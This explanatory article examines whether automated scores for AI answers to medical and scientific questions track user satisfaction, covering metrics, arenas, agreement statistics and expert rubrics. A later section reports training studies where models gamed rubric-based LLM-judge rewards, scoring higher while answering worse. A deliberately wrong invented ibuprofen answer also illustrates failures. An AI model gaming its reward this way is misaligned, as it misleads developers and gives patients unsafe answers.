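# Whether automated quality scores for medical and scientific answers track user satisfaction

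## What the scores measure and what they are meant to predict

Automated quality scores are numbers that software assigns to an AI system's answers so that people do not have to grade every answer. For medical and scientific questions, they range from a count of citations to a grade from a second AI model. Each is a proxy measure, an easily computed stand-in for the quantity that matters. That quantity is often user satisfaction, which is how well the person who asked says the answer met their need.

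Automated scores are appealing largely because they cost less than human grading. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, paid specialists $3.25 for each pair of answers they compared, and the specialists reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people graded the output of large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), but described automated metrics as dominant in the wider healthcare literature. It is much less clear how well these scores predict satisfaction. Medicine adds another difficulty, because a patient may be pleased with an answer that does harm.

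### One question and two answers

A patient taking a blood thinner after a clot in the leg might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The medical answer is fairly settled. Blood thinners, or anticoagulants, slow clotting, and ibuprofen is one of the NSAIDs, a family of painkillers that raise the risk of bleeding further. A Danish team studied 51,794 people who took anticoagulants for a clot. According to the European Society of Cardiology's *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID painkillers*, those who also took ibuprofen had 1.79 times the risk of an internal bleed, and those who took any NSAID had 2.09 times the risk. Britain's NHS tells people on anticoagulants to take paracetamol instead.

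Here are two invented answers. The long one reads:

> No, ibuprofen is generally not safe with a blood thinner, even for a few days, unless a doctor who knows your history has approved it. Ibuprofen eases pain by blocking the enzymes that produce prostaglandins, but combining it with a blood thinner raises the risk of serious bleeding. Taking it with food doesn't remove that risk. A pharmacist can suggest a safer painkiller and check whether other products you take contain ibuprofen.

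Suppose that every sentence after the first links to a reputable medical page, and that the page does back the sentence. The short answer has no links:

> Avoid it. Together they can cause dangerous bleeding. Paracetamol is the safer choice.

The long answer is fluent and mostly sound, but relying on its first sentence could put the patient in hospital, and it never uses the word "bleeding".

Some scores also need a reference answer, one that an expert has written or approved. Let a doctor supply this one:

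> No, taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises your risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is a safer choice, and it's best to ask your pharmacist before taking any other painkiller.

### The families of scores

The simplest scores are surface counts, such as length and number of citations, which require only the text. The long answer has 55 words and three citations, and the short one has 13 words and none, so the long answer scores higher on both.

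Word-overlap scores compare an answer with the reference by counting the words, or runs of words, that the two share. The best known are ROUGE, which came from summarization research, and BLEU, which came from machine translation. In the simplest version of ROUGE, the long answer matches 18 of the doctor's 24 words, and the short answer matches only two, "bleeding" and "paracetamol". Yet the six words the long answer lacks ("no", "raises", "serious", "bleeding", "paracetamol" and "instead") carry all of the advice. Dividing by the length of the answer instead of the reference narrows the gap (33% against 15%) but doesn't reverse it. BLEU also rewards longer shared runs, so it would favour the long answer even more, because that answer repeats the doctor's last eight words exactly. Other wording could produce the opposite result, so this example shows that word overlap can fail badly, but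 not how often it does.

Embedding similarity is meant to fix this by comparing meanings. A model turns words or sentences into vectors, which are lists of numbers that tend to be close together when the texts have related meanings. The score measures how close the two texts are, and BERTScore is the best-known example. "Dangerous bleeding" is now close to "serious bleeding", which helps the short answer. But the long answer is still close to the reference in topic and phrasing, and a "yes" and a "no" about the same drug can have rather similar vectors. It is hard to guess which answer would score higher without computing the scores.

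Another approach measures citation support, or whether each cited source backs the claim it is attached to. All three of the long answer's citations pass. A stricter check that also penalizes claims without a source would mark down the long answer's first sentence and all of the short answer. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, used a related score for systems that answer patients' questions from hospital notes. It compares the sentences an answer cites with those that annotators marked as relevant. An answer loses marks for every essential sentence it fails to cite, so this score can detect omissions, but someone has to annotate the notes first.

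The last family of scores comes from LLM judges, which are large language models that grade answers or pick the better of two. They follow either a general instruction or a rubric, a written list of points to check. A doctor's rubric for the ibuprofen question might list three points: warning of bleeding, naming a safer painkiller and sending the patient to a pharmacist. The short answer earns two of those points and the long answer one at most. Without a rubric, the judgment depends heavily on the instruction. Tam and colleagues called the use of language models as evaluators problematic in 2024, but models have improved a great deal since, and this drug interaction is textbook material. A strong current model would very likely choose the short answer if the instruction mentioned safety. That is less certain if the instruction is to reward thoroughness and good sourcing.

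### What developers do with a score

One use of automatic scores is to choose between systems. Soni and Demner-Fushman compared 28 systems on 100 patient cases. Three medical students each judged all 2,800 answers on three criteria, for a total of 25,200 judgments. Adding another system would require 900 more. An automatic score that relies on 100 reference answers can rank the new system with no further human work. The score can be wrong about many individual answers and still be useful for ranking, as long as its errors affect every system about equally.

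Errors in a score matter much more when the score is used for training. A developer has the model write several answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The errors no longer average out, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. A developer who rewards citation counts will get more citations, whether or not readers find them useful. Rewarding overlap with a doctor's wording may produce answers that sound like the doctor's but give the wrong advice.

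A company may also monitor a product after release to catch a drop in quality after an update or to find individual answers that a person should review. New patient questions don't come with reference answers, so ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore are of little use in their ordinary form. The remaining options are surface counts, citation checks, LLM judges and any feedback users volunteer. A score used for monitoring needs to flag individual problems, such as the ibuprofen answer, as well as measure average quality correctly.

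### Four different targets

Researchers often say they check a score against "human judgment", but that phrase can mean several things, and the two ibuprofen answers would fare differently on each.

A preference vote is a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same question. Websites called arenas collect these votes from the public by showing two answers from unnamed models side by side. A vote is relative, so the winning answer can still be bad. It also depends on what the voter knows. One of the specialists in the study by Xu and colleagues marked down an answer about blood clots for the false claim that blood thinners break up clots, an error that most lay readers would probably miss. Voters also see two answers, while a patient in ordinary use sees only one. A patient who saw both ibuprofen answers would notice that they contradict each other and might go and check.

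Reported satisfaction is the asker's own judgment of that one answer. Tam and colleagues define it as the model meeting or exceeding the user's expectations of "response quality, relevance, and interaction experience". The long answer could do very well on this measure because it gives the patient permission to take a familiar painkiller, explains how the drug works and supplies links.

Experts rate an answer's quality against medical knowledge, but the result depends on the questions on the rating form. Soni and Demner-Fushman's raters marked "yes" for whether an output answers the question if it contained a full, direct and explicit answer. Both ibuprofen answers meet that definition, including the wrong one. The long answer would fail another of their three criteria, which covers general knowledge and includes a label for incorrect statements. A study that reports agreement with experts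 only on whether outputs answer the question therefore provides rather little evidence about safety.

Scores may also be meant to predict what happens to the patient afterwards, including whether they take the ibuprofen and whether a bleed follows. Satisfaction is a poor guide to this, even when measured later. Serious bleeds are uncommon for any one person over a few days, so most patients who followed the long answer would have less back pain and come to no harm. If surveyed a month later, they might well favour that answer. The extra risk shows up only across large numbers of people. The Danish team had national registries, but hardly anyone evaluating chatbot answers has comparable data.

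Most studies use preference votes or expert ratings, and few measure satisfaction directly. This is largely because researchers can hire people to vote on or grade answers to old questions at any time, whereas only the person who asked a question can report whether the answer met their need. The review by Tam and colleagues lists satisfaction as one of 17 dimensions on which people rated medical answers. Its table of examples cites one study for satisfaction and five for accuracy. The table is illustrative, however, and Tam and colleagues also note that evaluations in urology often use satisfaction surveys, so the true number for satisfaction is higher than one. Even Soni and Demner-Fushman, who worked with questions from patients, took their ratings from medical students.

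### The same question in search-engine research

Search engine researchers faced this problem a generation earlier. They score an engine in the laboratory by running a fixed set of queries and checking how high it ranks the documents that assessors judged relevant. Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, tested whether a higher score helps people search. They had 24 librarians and graduate students use both a standard ranking formula and a newer one that had scored 81% higher on 14 earlier topics. The searchers had 20 minutes per topic to find, for example, every country that imports Cuban sugar. They found 39% of the correct items with the newer formula and 33% with the standard one. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic. On a topic about declining birth rates, the laboratory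 score more than quadrupled with the newer formula, but the searchers did no better.

This result is weaker evidence against laboratory scores than it first appears. On the six topics that people searched, the newer formula's laboratory advantage shrank to 17.6%, close to the searchers' gain of 18.2%, and six topics were too few to separate a gain of that size from noise. Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, repeated the comparison with short factual questions. According to *The Good and the Bad System*, by Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, the 24 participants again did not answer significantly more questions with the better-scoring system. People on the weaker system kept up by typing about three times as many queries. In a medical version of the experiment, *Factors Associated with Success in Searching MEDLINE and Applying Evidence*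 (2002), medical and nurse practitioner students searched the research literature to answer clinical questions. Getting the answer right was not associated with how many of the relevant articles they found, as a share of the total, or with the share of their retrieved articles that were relevant.

Later, larger studies gave more support to the scores. In 2008 Al-Maskari and colleagues gave 56 people the best and the worst of three search engines for each of 56 topics. People saved more relevant documents with the better engine (3.37 against 2.21 per topic). They were also more satisfied with it, but the difference was small (2.34 against 2.04 on a four-point scale) even though the laboratory scores differed fourfold. The difference in satisfaction was even smaller, and not statistically significant, in the quarter of topics where the engines differed most.

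In *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010) asked 296 online workers to compare lists of results side by side. The workers preferred the list with the higher laboratory score in about 65% of pairs. When both lists contained something relevant, a plain count of relevant documents agreed with their choice in only 49% of pairs and contradicted it in 42%, while scores that accounted for position in the list did somewhat better. Sanderson and colleagues cautioned that these preferences do not show whether people are more satisfied or more likely to find what they need.

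They attribute part of the difficulty to people adapting to a poor search engine by searching harder. People can only adapt this way if they notice that the results are poor. A patient can ask a chatbot a second question as easily as a searcher can type a second query, but nothing in the long ibuprofen answer gives the patient a reason to ask one.

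## How a score is tested against people's judgments

The search-engine experiments were an early form of meta-evaluation, which means testing an evaluation method, usually by comparing its results with people's judgments. The usual procedure for AI answers is simpler than watching people search. Researchers collect people's votes or ratings on a set of answers and compute the automatic score for the same answers. They then measure how often the score matches people's judgments and compare that with how often people agree with each other.

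### One test from start to finish

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to a scoring method for long, cited reports on computer science questions. They hired five experts at about $31 an hour. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading reports from three of six AI systems and awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Ranking three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, so 200 questions gave 600 pairs. Two experts judged each pair.

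An LLM judge then graded the same reports on coverage, relevance and two aspects of citation support, and the score was the average of the four grades. In each pair, the report with the higher score counted as better, unless the scores were close enough to count as a tie. The result matched the experts' judgment on 51.6% of pairs.

Random guessing would have matched the expert's verdict only a third of the time, not half, because each pair had three possible outcomes. A more useful comparison is inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two people judging the same answers reach the same verdict, and here it was 55.0%. The score predicted an expert's verdict almost as well as a second expert did, though neither predicted it very well.

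A score can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. If there are no ties and each expert sides with the majority view with probability *p*, independently of the others, then two experts agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an arena where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, a second expert judged 400 pairs and agreed with the first on 82%. That corresponds to a *p* of 0.9, so a score that always matched the majority would agree with a single expert 90% of the time. These assumptions are too simple, but scores do sometimes agree with experts more than a second expert does. Hwang and colleagues list an earlier benchmark on which an LLM judge agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs and the experts agreed with each other on 68.4%.

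When Zhao and colleagues asked their experts to judge the same pairs again at least two weeks later, the experts repeated their verdicts 94% of the time. Some may have remembered their earlier choices, but the gap between 94% and 82% suggests that much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste or knowledge. Averaging more votes would therefore give a better estimate of the majority view but wouldn't help a score predict what a particular reader wants.

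For user satisfaction, the choice of judge is a bigger problem. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from members of the public on chatbots that search the web. Each voter had asked the question and knew its purpose. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, outside experts agreed with the asker's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance. A score could closely match hired experts' judgments and still often fail to predict which answer askers prefer.

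### Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau-b

The percentages above are all forms of pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which two sets of verdicts match. The other common statistic is Kendall's tau-b, which also compares pairs but subtracts the disagreements from the agreements. Here is an invented example with four systems:

| System | Readers' average rating | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
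| W | 4.5 | 80 |
| X | 4.0 | 85 |
| Y | 4.0 | 60 |
| Z | 2.0 | 40 |

Four systems make six pairs. Readers' ratings and the automated scores give the same order for four of those pairs (W above Y, and W, X and Y each above Z). They disagree on the order of W and X. Readers rate X and Y equally, but X has the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 4 out of 6, or 67%.

The formula for tau-b is

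$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs in the same order, *D* the number in opposite orders, *T_h* the number with a tie only in the human ratings and *T_m* the number with a tie only in the automatic score. In the example this gives (4 − 1) / √(6 × 5), or about 0.55. A value of 1 means identical orders, −1 means reversed orders, and 0 is what random ordering would give on average.

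When there are no ties, tau-b is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so a tau-b of 0.40 means that 70% of pairs are in the right order. Hwang and colleagues found a tau-b of 0.40 when they ranked whole systems but only 0.25 when they ranked individual reports, so it matters which of the two a study reports.

### Ties and the choice of systems

Dropping the tied pair from the example would raise pairwise accuracy from 67% to 80% without any change in the score. Real data can contain many ties. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of scores for machine translation, reports that experts rated 42% to 53% of pairs as equal, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

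Tau-b gives no credit for predicting a tie correctly. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six hypothetical translations, which make 15 pairs. One score gets one pair wrong and another gets six wrong, yet their tau-b values are 0.78 and 0.77. Pairwise accuracy with ties included is 93% for the first score and 60% for the second.

Tau-b can also be gamed. If a score gives every translation of a sentence the same value, tau-b is undefined because its denominator is zero, and in practice evaluators leave that sentence out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one score into a few coarse bands, which removed many of the hard sentences this way and greatly improved the score's apparent correlation.

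They recommend pairwise accuracy for these reasons, but a score with several decimal places almost never produces an exact tie, so it gets almost every human tie wrong. Their solution, tie calibration, treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen to give the highest accuracy. Hwang and colleagues instead chose a threshold that gave the score about as many ties as the experts declared. This is the more cautious choice when there is only one dataset, because it uses only the number of human ties, not which pairs were tied.

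Ties also affect measured agreement between experts. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that giving these half-ties half credit raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. But the experts disagreed on only 45% of pairs, so half credit for every one of them would raise agreement only to 77.5%. The higher figure would make sense if half-ties were about 28% of all pairs and received full credit. In that case, the experts picked opposite winners on only about 17% of pairs, which is much less conflict than 55.0% agreement suggests.

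Zhao and colleagues collected 13,204 arena votes, of which 734 were ties and 187 marked both answers as bad. They excluded ties when they tested LLM judges. That is reasonable if the aim is to see whether a judge can pick a winner, but it also leaves out the pairs in which both answers were bad, and those pairs may matter most in medicine.

Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the best and worst of their six systems, the automatic score matched the experts on 83.7% of pairs. When they kept only the top two, the same scoring method matched on 43.4%. A high agreement figure may therefore mean only that the systems were easy to tell apart, whereas developers usually want to compare systems of similar quality.

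### From votes to coefficients

Agreement figures don't show which features of an answer go with winning. For that, researchers fit a statistical model to the votes. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength *β_i* and sets the probability that it beats system *j* at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Systems of equal strength each win half the time, and a system whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins about 73% of the time. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The model doesn't allow for ties, so Zhao and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for each system.

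A system's strength in this model includes everything that wins votes. If voters like long answers, a system that writes at length will look strong whether or not its content is better. Style control tries to separate the two by adding a term for the difference in style:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma z)}}$$

Here *z* is the difference between the two answers on a feature, such as length, and *γ* is a coefficient that the software estimates along with the strengths. Each feature has its own *z* and *γ*.

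Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced this method to the best-known public arena. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Controlling for length and formatting changed the rankings noticeably. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

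Miroyan and colleagues report coefficients of 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length, which are easier to interpret as probabilities. If two answers come from equally strong systems and differ only in citations, by one unit of standardised difference, the answer with more citations wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.209), or about 55%. If they differ only in length, again by one unit, the longer answer wins about 58% of the time. These units are not single citations or words.

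These effects are modest. A score that only counted citations would pick the voter's favourite in 55% of pairs like these. The effect is even smaller when one system is much stronger. If that system already wins 90% of the time, an extra unit of length raises its win rate to only about 93%. But a small advantage on every question can still change a leaderboard when the systems are closely matched.

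### Effects that vary between questions

Style control in this form assumes that a feature has the same effect everywhere. Extra length would help as much on a question about drug interactions as on one about medieval history, whichever two systems wrote the answers. A mixed-effects model drops that assumption. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used one to reanalyse 12,249 of the SciArena votes. Its general form is

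$$\text{logit}\,P(y = 1 \mid u) = X\beta + Zu$$

where *y* = 1 means that the first answer won, and the logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The coefficients in *β* (the fixed effects) apply to all votes. The terms in *u* (the random effects) are departures from that average for particular groups of votes, and *X* and *Z* hold the features and groups that belong to each vote. In SciArena the groups were 480 pairs of models, 25 subjects and six types of question. The effect of length on a given medical question might be the overall effect, plus an adjustment for medicine, plus another for the two models involved.

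Many of these groups contain few votes, so separate estimates for each would be very noisy. The model therefore assumes that the adjustments follow a normal distribution centred on zero, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. It also gives more realistic estimates of uncertainty, since a hundred votes on the same two models are weaker evidence of a general preference than a hundred votes on different models. Hou and colleagues could not let every effect vary in every way, so they started with the fullest model they thought feasible and removed terms that the data could not support.

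The choice of statistical model can change the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues' simpler regression gave small positive coefficients for both citation count and length. In Hou and colleagues' analysis of largely the same votes, answers with more citations won slightly less often, and length had no clear effect. Besides random effects, Hou and colleagues' model added the diversity of the sources cited and the amount of content that appeared in one answer but not the other. Each coefficient describes an association with the other features in the model held constant, so the citation coefficients in the two analyses measure different things.

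### Features that travel together

Longer answers usually contain more content and more citations. If these features always rose together, a regression could not separate their effects on votes. The usual check is the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. Hou and colleagues found values below 2 for all their features, so the others predicted less than half of the variation in any one of them, and the overlap widened the margins of error by a factor of at most about 1.4. The features therefore vary independently enough to estimate a separate coefficient for each.

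This check covers only the features in the model. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If the model includes length but has no measure of reasoning, the length coefficient will include some of the benefit of the reasoning. Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, similarly warns that positive tone, which it controls for, may go along with better answers. Miroyan and colleagues and Hou and colleagues describe their results as correlations, not causes, so a coefficient of 0.334 does not show that padding an answer will win votes.

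A randomised experiment that changes one feature and holds the rest fixed avoids this problem. Researchers could show a group of readers the short ibuprofen answer, with three links added for a random half. Apart from chance, any difference in votes or satisfaction would then be due to the links. Li and colleagues name randomised trials as the next step for their method.

Experiments of this kind are much rarer than regressions. Miroyan and colleagues ran one on live voters, randomly displaying citations in either a standard format or the style of the company that made the model. The format had no significant effect on votes, but they did not randomize the number of citations. Hou and colleagues altered only the reference lists of answers, for example by inserting wrong years or scrambling titles. These two changes reduced preference for the altered answers by about 6 to 20 percentage points.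 However, the judges were four language models, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about readers.

### What selection does to a correlation

If a score passes these tests and correlates with satisfaction at 0.4 across a large collection of existing answers, how much more satisfied will readers be when a developer uses it to pick the best answers?

If the score and satisfaction are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and average satisfaction changes with the score in a straight line), expected satisfaction can be calculated from their correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, and both measured in standard deviations from their averages, an answer with score *s* has an expected satisfaction of 0.4 × *s*. An answer two standard deviations above average on the score is therefore expected to be only 0.8 above average on satisfaction, and it has roughly a 19% chance of below-average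 satisfaction.

The shortfall arises because an extremely high score usually has several sources, and only some of them please readers. Picking the highest-scoring answers also selects for the others, such as stock phrases that happen to match the reference answer.

The correlation is also weaker among the selected answers. Under the same assumptions, it falls from 0.4 to about 0.18 within the top tenth by score, because those answers have fairly similar scores while user satisfaction with them varies nearly as much as it does across all answers. A score that helps remove bad answers may therefore be of little help in choosing between good ones.

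In the cases so far, choosing answers by their score still raises satisfaction, though less than hoped. Training a model to score higher can have worse results, because it produces new kinds of answers for which the old correlation may not hold. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, usually refers to this kind of case: once people make a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure.

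In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions that came with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, checked each answer against the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of rubric points it marked as satisfied. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to 1,000 separate health questions with rubrics written by physicians.

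At first both grades rose. The stronger judge's grade peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's grade kept rising to 72%. The decline was fairly small for medical questions, where the stronger judge's grade averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of the 600 steps. In a parallel experiment on scientific questions, the stronger judge's grade fell 22 points from its peak. According to Yang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2022 for reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences.

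The stronger judge is also a language model, so its grades don't measure what patients or doctors thought. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the judge would shift its whole curve up or down and could not make it fall while the other curve rose. That is a good argument, but they acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers change. As a partial remedy, they also tested ignoring a random half of the rubric at each training step so that the model could not rely on the same easy points every time. This raised the stronger judge's grades late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science.

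Using a better judge during training helps more but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the new rubric points a model earned at each stage of medical training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new points that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a more accurate training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the model's results on an outside medical benchmark kept improving. But when strong models compared whole answers without a rubric, they still preferred the model's answers from before this training. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less factually accurate and less concise.

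How the points are added up also seems to matter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to weighted sums, which let a model make up for missing a critical point by collecting several easy ones. After training on medical questions, the model's answers covered more of the rubric but were less appropriate than the untrained model's, judged on separate criteria from physicians. Grouping the criteria into sets that an answer had to satisfy together improved appropriateness without reducing coverage.

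The pattern also appears with newer judges. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports health training runs that used GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini as judges. The reward rose in these runs while grades from a panel of three stronger models fell. A developer who trains on a score therefore has to compare it with people's judgments again on the new answers, since the agreement measured on the old ones may no longer apply.

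## Four views on which measure to trust

Comparing a score with people's judgments is useful only if those are the right judgments, and researchers disagree about which ones are. Some accept automatic scores, at least for ranking systems. Others trust the vote of the person who asked the question, and others want experts to rate each quality of an answer separately. In medicine, some argue that none of these can replace a direct measure of safety. The positions overlap, partly because their holders have different uses in mind. Someone ranking 28 systems needs less from a measure than someone deciding whether patients can safely use one of them.

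### Automatic scores are enough for ranking systems

One argument for automatic scores is speed. Soni and Demner-Fushman, of the US National Library of Medicine, point out that developers release models, and build medical products on them, faster than experts can grade the answers. Multiple-choice exams are quick to mark, but models can do well on them by matching superficial patterns, so a good evaluation needs free-text answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman also argue that a field improves what it can measure. Shared datasets with automatic scoring, such as SQuAD for reading comprehension, let researchers test ideas quickly, while waiting for expert review slows them down.

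A developer choosing between systems mainly cares about averages, which are much more stable than ratings of single answers. When two medical students in this study judged whether the same output answered the question, they agreed only 58% of the time. But ranking the 28 systems by one student's rating per answer gave nearly the same order as using all three ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.96). This shows how much noise averaging over 100 cases removes, though the figure is slightly inflated because the single ratings were also part of the full set.

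The best automatic score for this criterion was BERTScore with clinicians' reference answers. Its ranking had a tau of 0.56 with the students' ranking, which means the two agree on the order of roughly 78% of pairs of systems. A tau of 0.56 is useful for a score that costs very little to run, but it is well below 0.96. The students' result also weakens the argument about cost, because if one rating per answer is enough, adding a system takes 300 human judgments instead of 900.

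Soni and Demner-Fushman would use scores to compare systems and to notice when an update makes one worse, and would reserve experts' time for ambiguous or high-risk answers. They do not want scores to replace people where safety is at stake. The main weakness of their approach is that a developer has to collect human ratings before knowing which score can replace them, because different scores worked best for different criteria.

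### The asker's vote is the standard

The researchers who run arenas trust the judgment of the person who asked. According to Miroyan and colleagues, "only the original user knows the hidden intent behind their prompt". A patient who asks about ibuprofen may want a quick yes or no, or may want to understand the risk, and an outside grader has to guess which. That would help explain why outside experts often disagreed with askers' votes in Search Arena. Miroyan and colleagues claim only that the winning answer fits the asker's preferences better, not that it is correct.

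Arenas also collect questions that the author of a fixed test might not think of. In Search Arena, only 19% of prompts were requests for a specific fact. Most of the others were requests for help such as analysis, recommendations or practical guidance. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern from an arena for clinicians. About a third of the questions were of the factual kind that medical exams test, another third concerned treatment, and about a fifth described a case to diagnose.

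Search Arena, SciArena and MedArena work in much the same way, and all three let voters declare a tie or reject both answers. The main differences are in who votes and what the models have to work with:

| | Search Arena | SciArena (first release) | MedArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anyone, without logging in | 102 researchers | 357 clinicians |
| Votes | 12,652, from 24,069 conversations | 13,204 | 1,571 |
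| Period | 18 March to 8 May 2025 | About three months, to 30 June 2025 | March to 1 November 2025 |
| Models | 13 | 23 | 12 |
| Sources | Each model searches the web | Both models get the same passages from papers | Three models can cite web pages |
| Presentation | Citation style varies at random | Plain text with uniform citations | Models keep their own formatting |

Search Arena had 11,650 users in 136 countries and collected about one vote per user, which makes it hard for a few people's tastes to dominate. But about half of the conversations ended without a vote, and Miroyan and colleagues caution that voters may not represent the wider population.

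Zhao and colleagues argue that members of the public can judge answers to general questions, but that scientific questions call for expertise. The researchers who voted in their SciArena had all published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training first. They cast about 129 votes each on average, so one person's taste counts for much more than it would if more people had cast fewer votes each.

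When a researcher submits a question, SciArena searches more than 100 million abstracts and the full text of 11.7 million papers, then gives both models the 30 highest-ranked passages. After the two models answer, another model removes formatting such as bold text and bullet points and puts the citations in a single style. A SciArena vote therefore mostly compares how well two models read and write, while a Search Arena vote also depends on what each model found. Zhao and colleagues later published an expanded version with more than 19,000 votes on 44 models.

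MedArena checks that its American voters are licensed. They sign in through Doximity, a professional network that more than 80% of US doctors have joined, or give their US healthcare provider identification number. Clinicians in other countries must also supply credentials, but Wu and colleagues do not verify them. Of the voters who stated their profession, 84% were physicians, and the rest included nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

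With 12 models, there are 66 possible pairs, so 1,571 votes average about 24 per pair. A win rate from 24 votes has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. The ranking therefore relies heavily on the Bradley–Terry model to combine results across opponents. Newer models have since replaced most of the models in all three arenas, which matters a lot for choosing a model today but less for studying what voters like.

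The clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds comparing two answers. That is much longer than the few seconds Wu and colleagues say is typical on a general arena, but short for the amount of text. The median winning answer had 4,386 characters and the median losing answer 3,804, or roughly 1,300 words together, which would take most people about five minutes to read. Some clinicians may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, but many probably voted after only skimming them.

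Wu and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to relying on votes, which is that "incorrect but persuasive answers could be over-preferred". This is a particular concern when patients vote, since people usually ask about things they don't know. But the three arenas provide little direct evidence on patients, because SciArena's voters are researchers, MedArena's are clinicians, and health is only one of many topics in Search Arena.

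### Experts should rate each quality separately

A vote does not record the voter's reasons, and Hou and colleagues suggest that even the voters may not know them. Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI think this makes an overall vote too coarse for many purposes.

Suppose a developer has an automatic score for how completely a report covers its topic, and the score often disagrees with experts' votes. The score may measure coverage badly, or it may measure coverage well and the experts may have cared more about something else, such as whether the sources support the claims. The developer can't tell which from the votes alone, but can find out by having experts rate coverage separately. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the coverage score agreed with experts' ratings of coverage much more often than with their overall preferences.

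On their rating form, experts mark passages that are off topic, grade coverage on a five-point scale and check five to eight central claims against the cited sources. If a form like this also had a line for accuracy, a doctor could give the long ibuprofen answer high marks for citation support and still record that its first sentence is dangerously wrong. A single vote against the answer would not show what was wrong with it.

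Hwang and colleagues still consider votes a good way to rank whole systems, but they want separate ratings for testing a particular score or judging single reports. They also recommend choosing judges to suit the purpose. If an evaluation requires deep knowledge, specialists should write and judge questions on their own topics. If it is meant to predict what general users think, people with a broader background may be better judges, because specialists notice things that those users would not. This advice conflicts with the arenas' practice of treating the asker as the right judge whatever the purpose.

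Separate ratings are slow to collect. Experts needed about 90 minutes to rate and rank three reports, roughly twice as long as they needed for ranking alone. The main weakness, however, is that an expert's overall impression can influence the supposedly separate ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect.

There is also evidence from law that breaking quality into parts can make judgments less accurate. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write three responses to each of 30 realistic legal tasks, using different prompts to vary the quality. Practising lawyers scored responses against detailed rubrics and, separately, chose the better of two responses.

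The lawyers' choices matched the intended order far more closely than their rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.15. The choices also took less than half as long. The difference was much smaller for single judgments, where choices matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%.

Averaging partly explains why such a modest advantage became so large. The study collected about 17 choices for each pair of versions. If each choice is independently right 67% of the time, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. For judgments that are right 54% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

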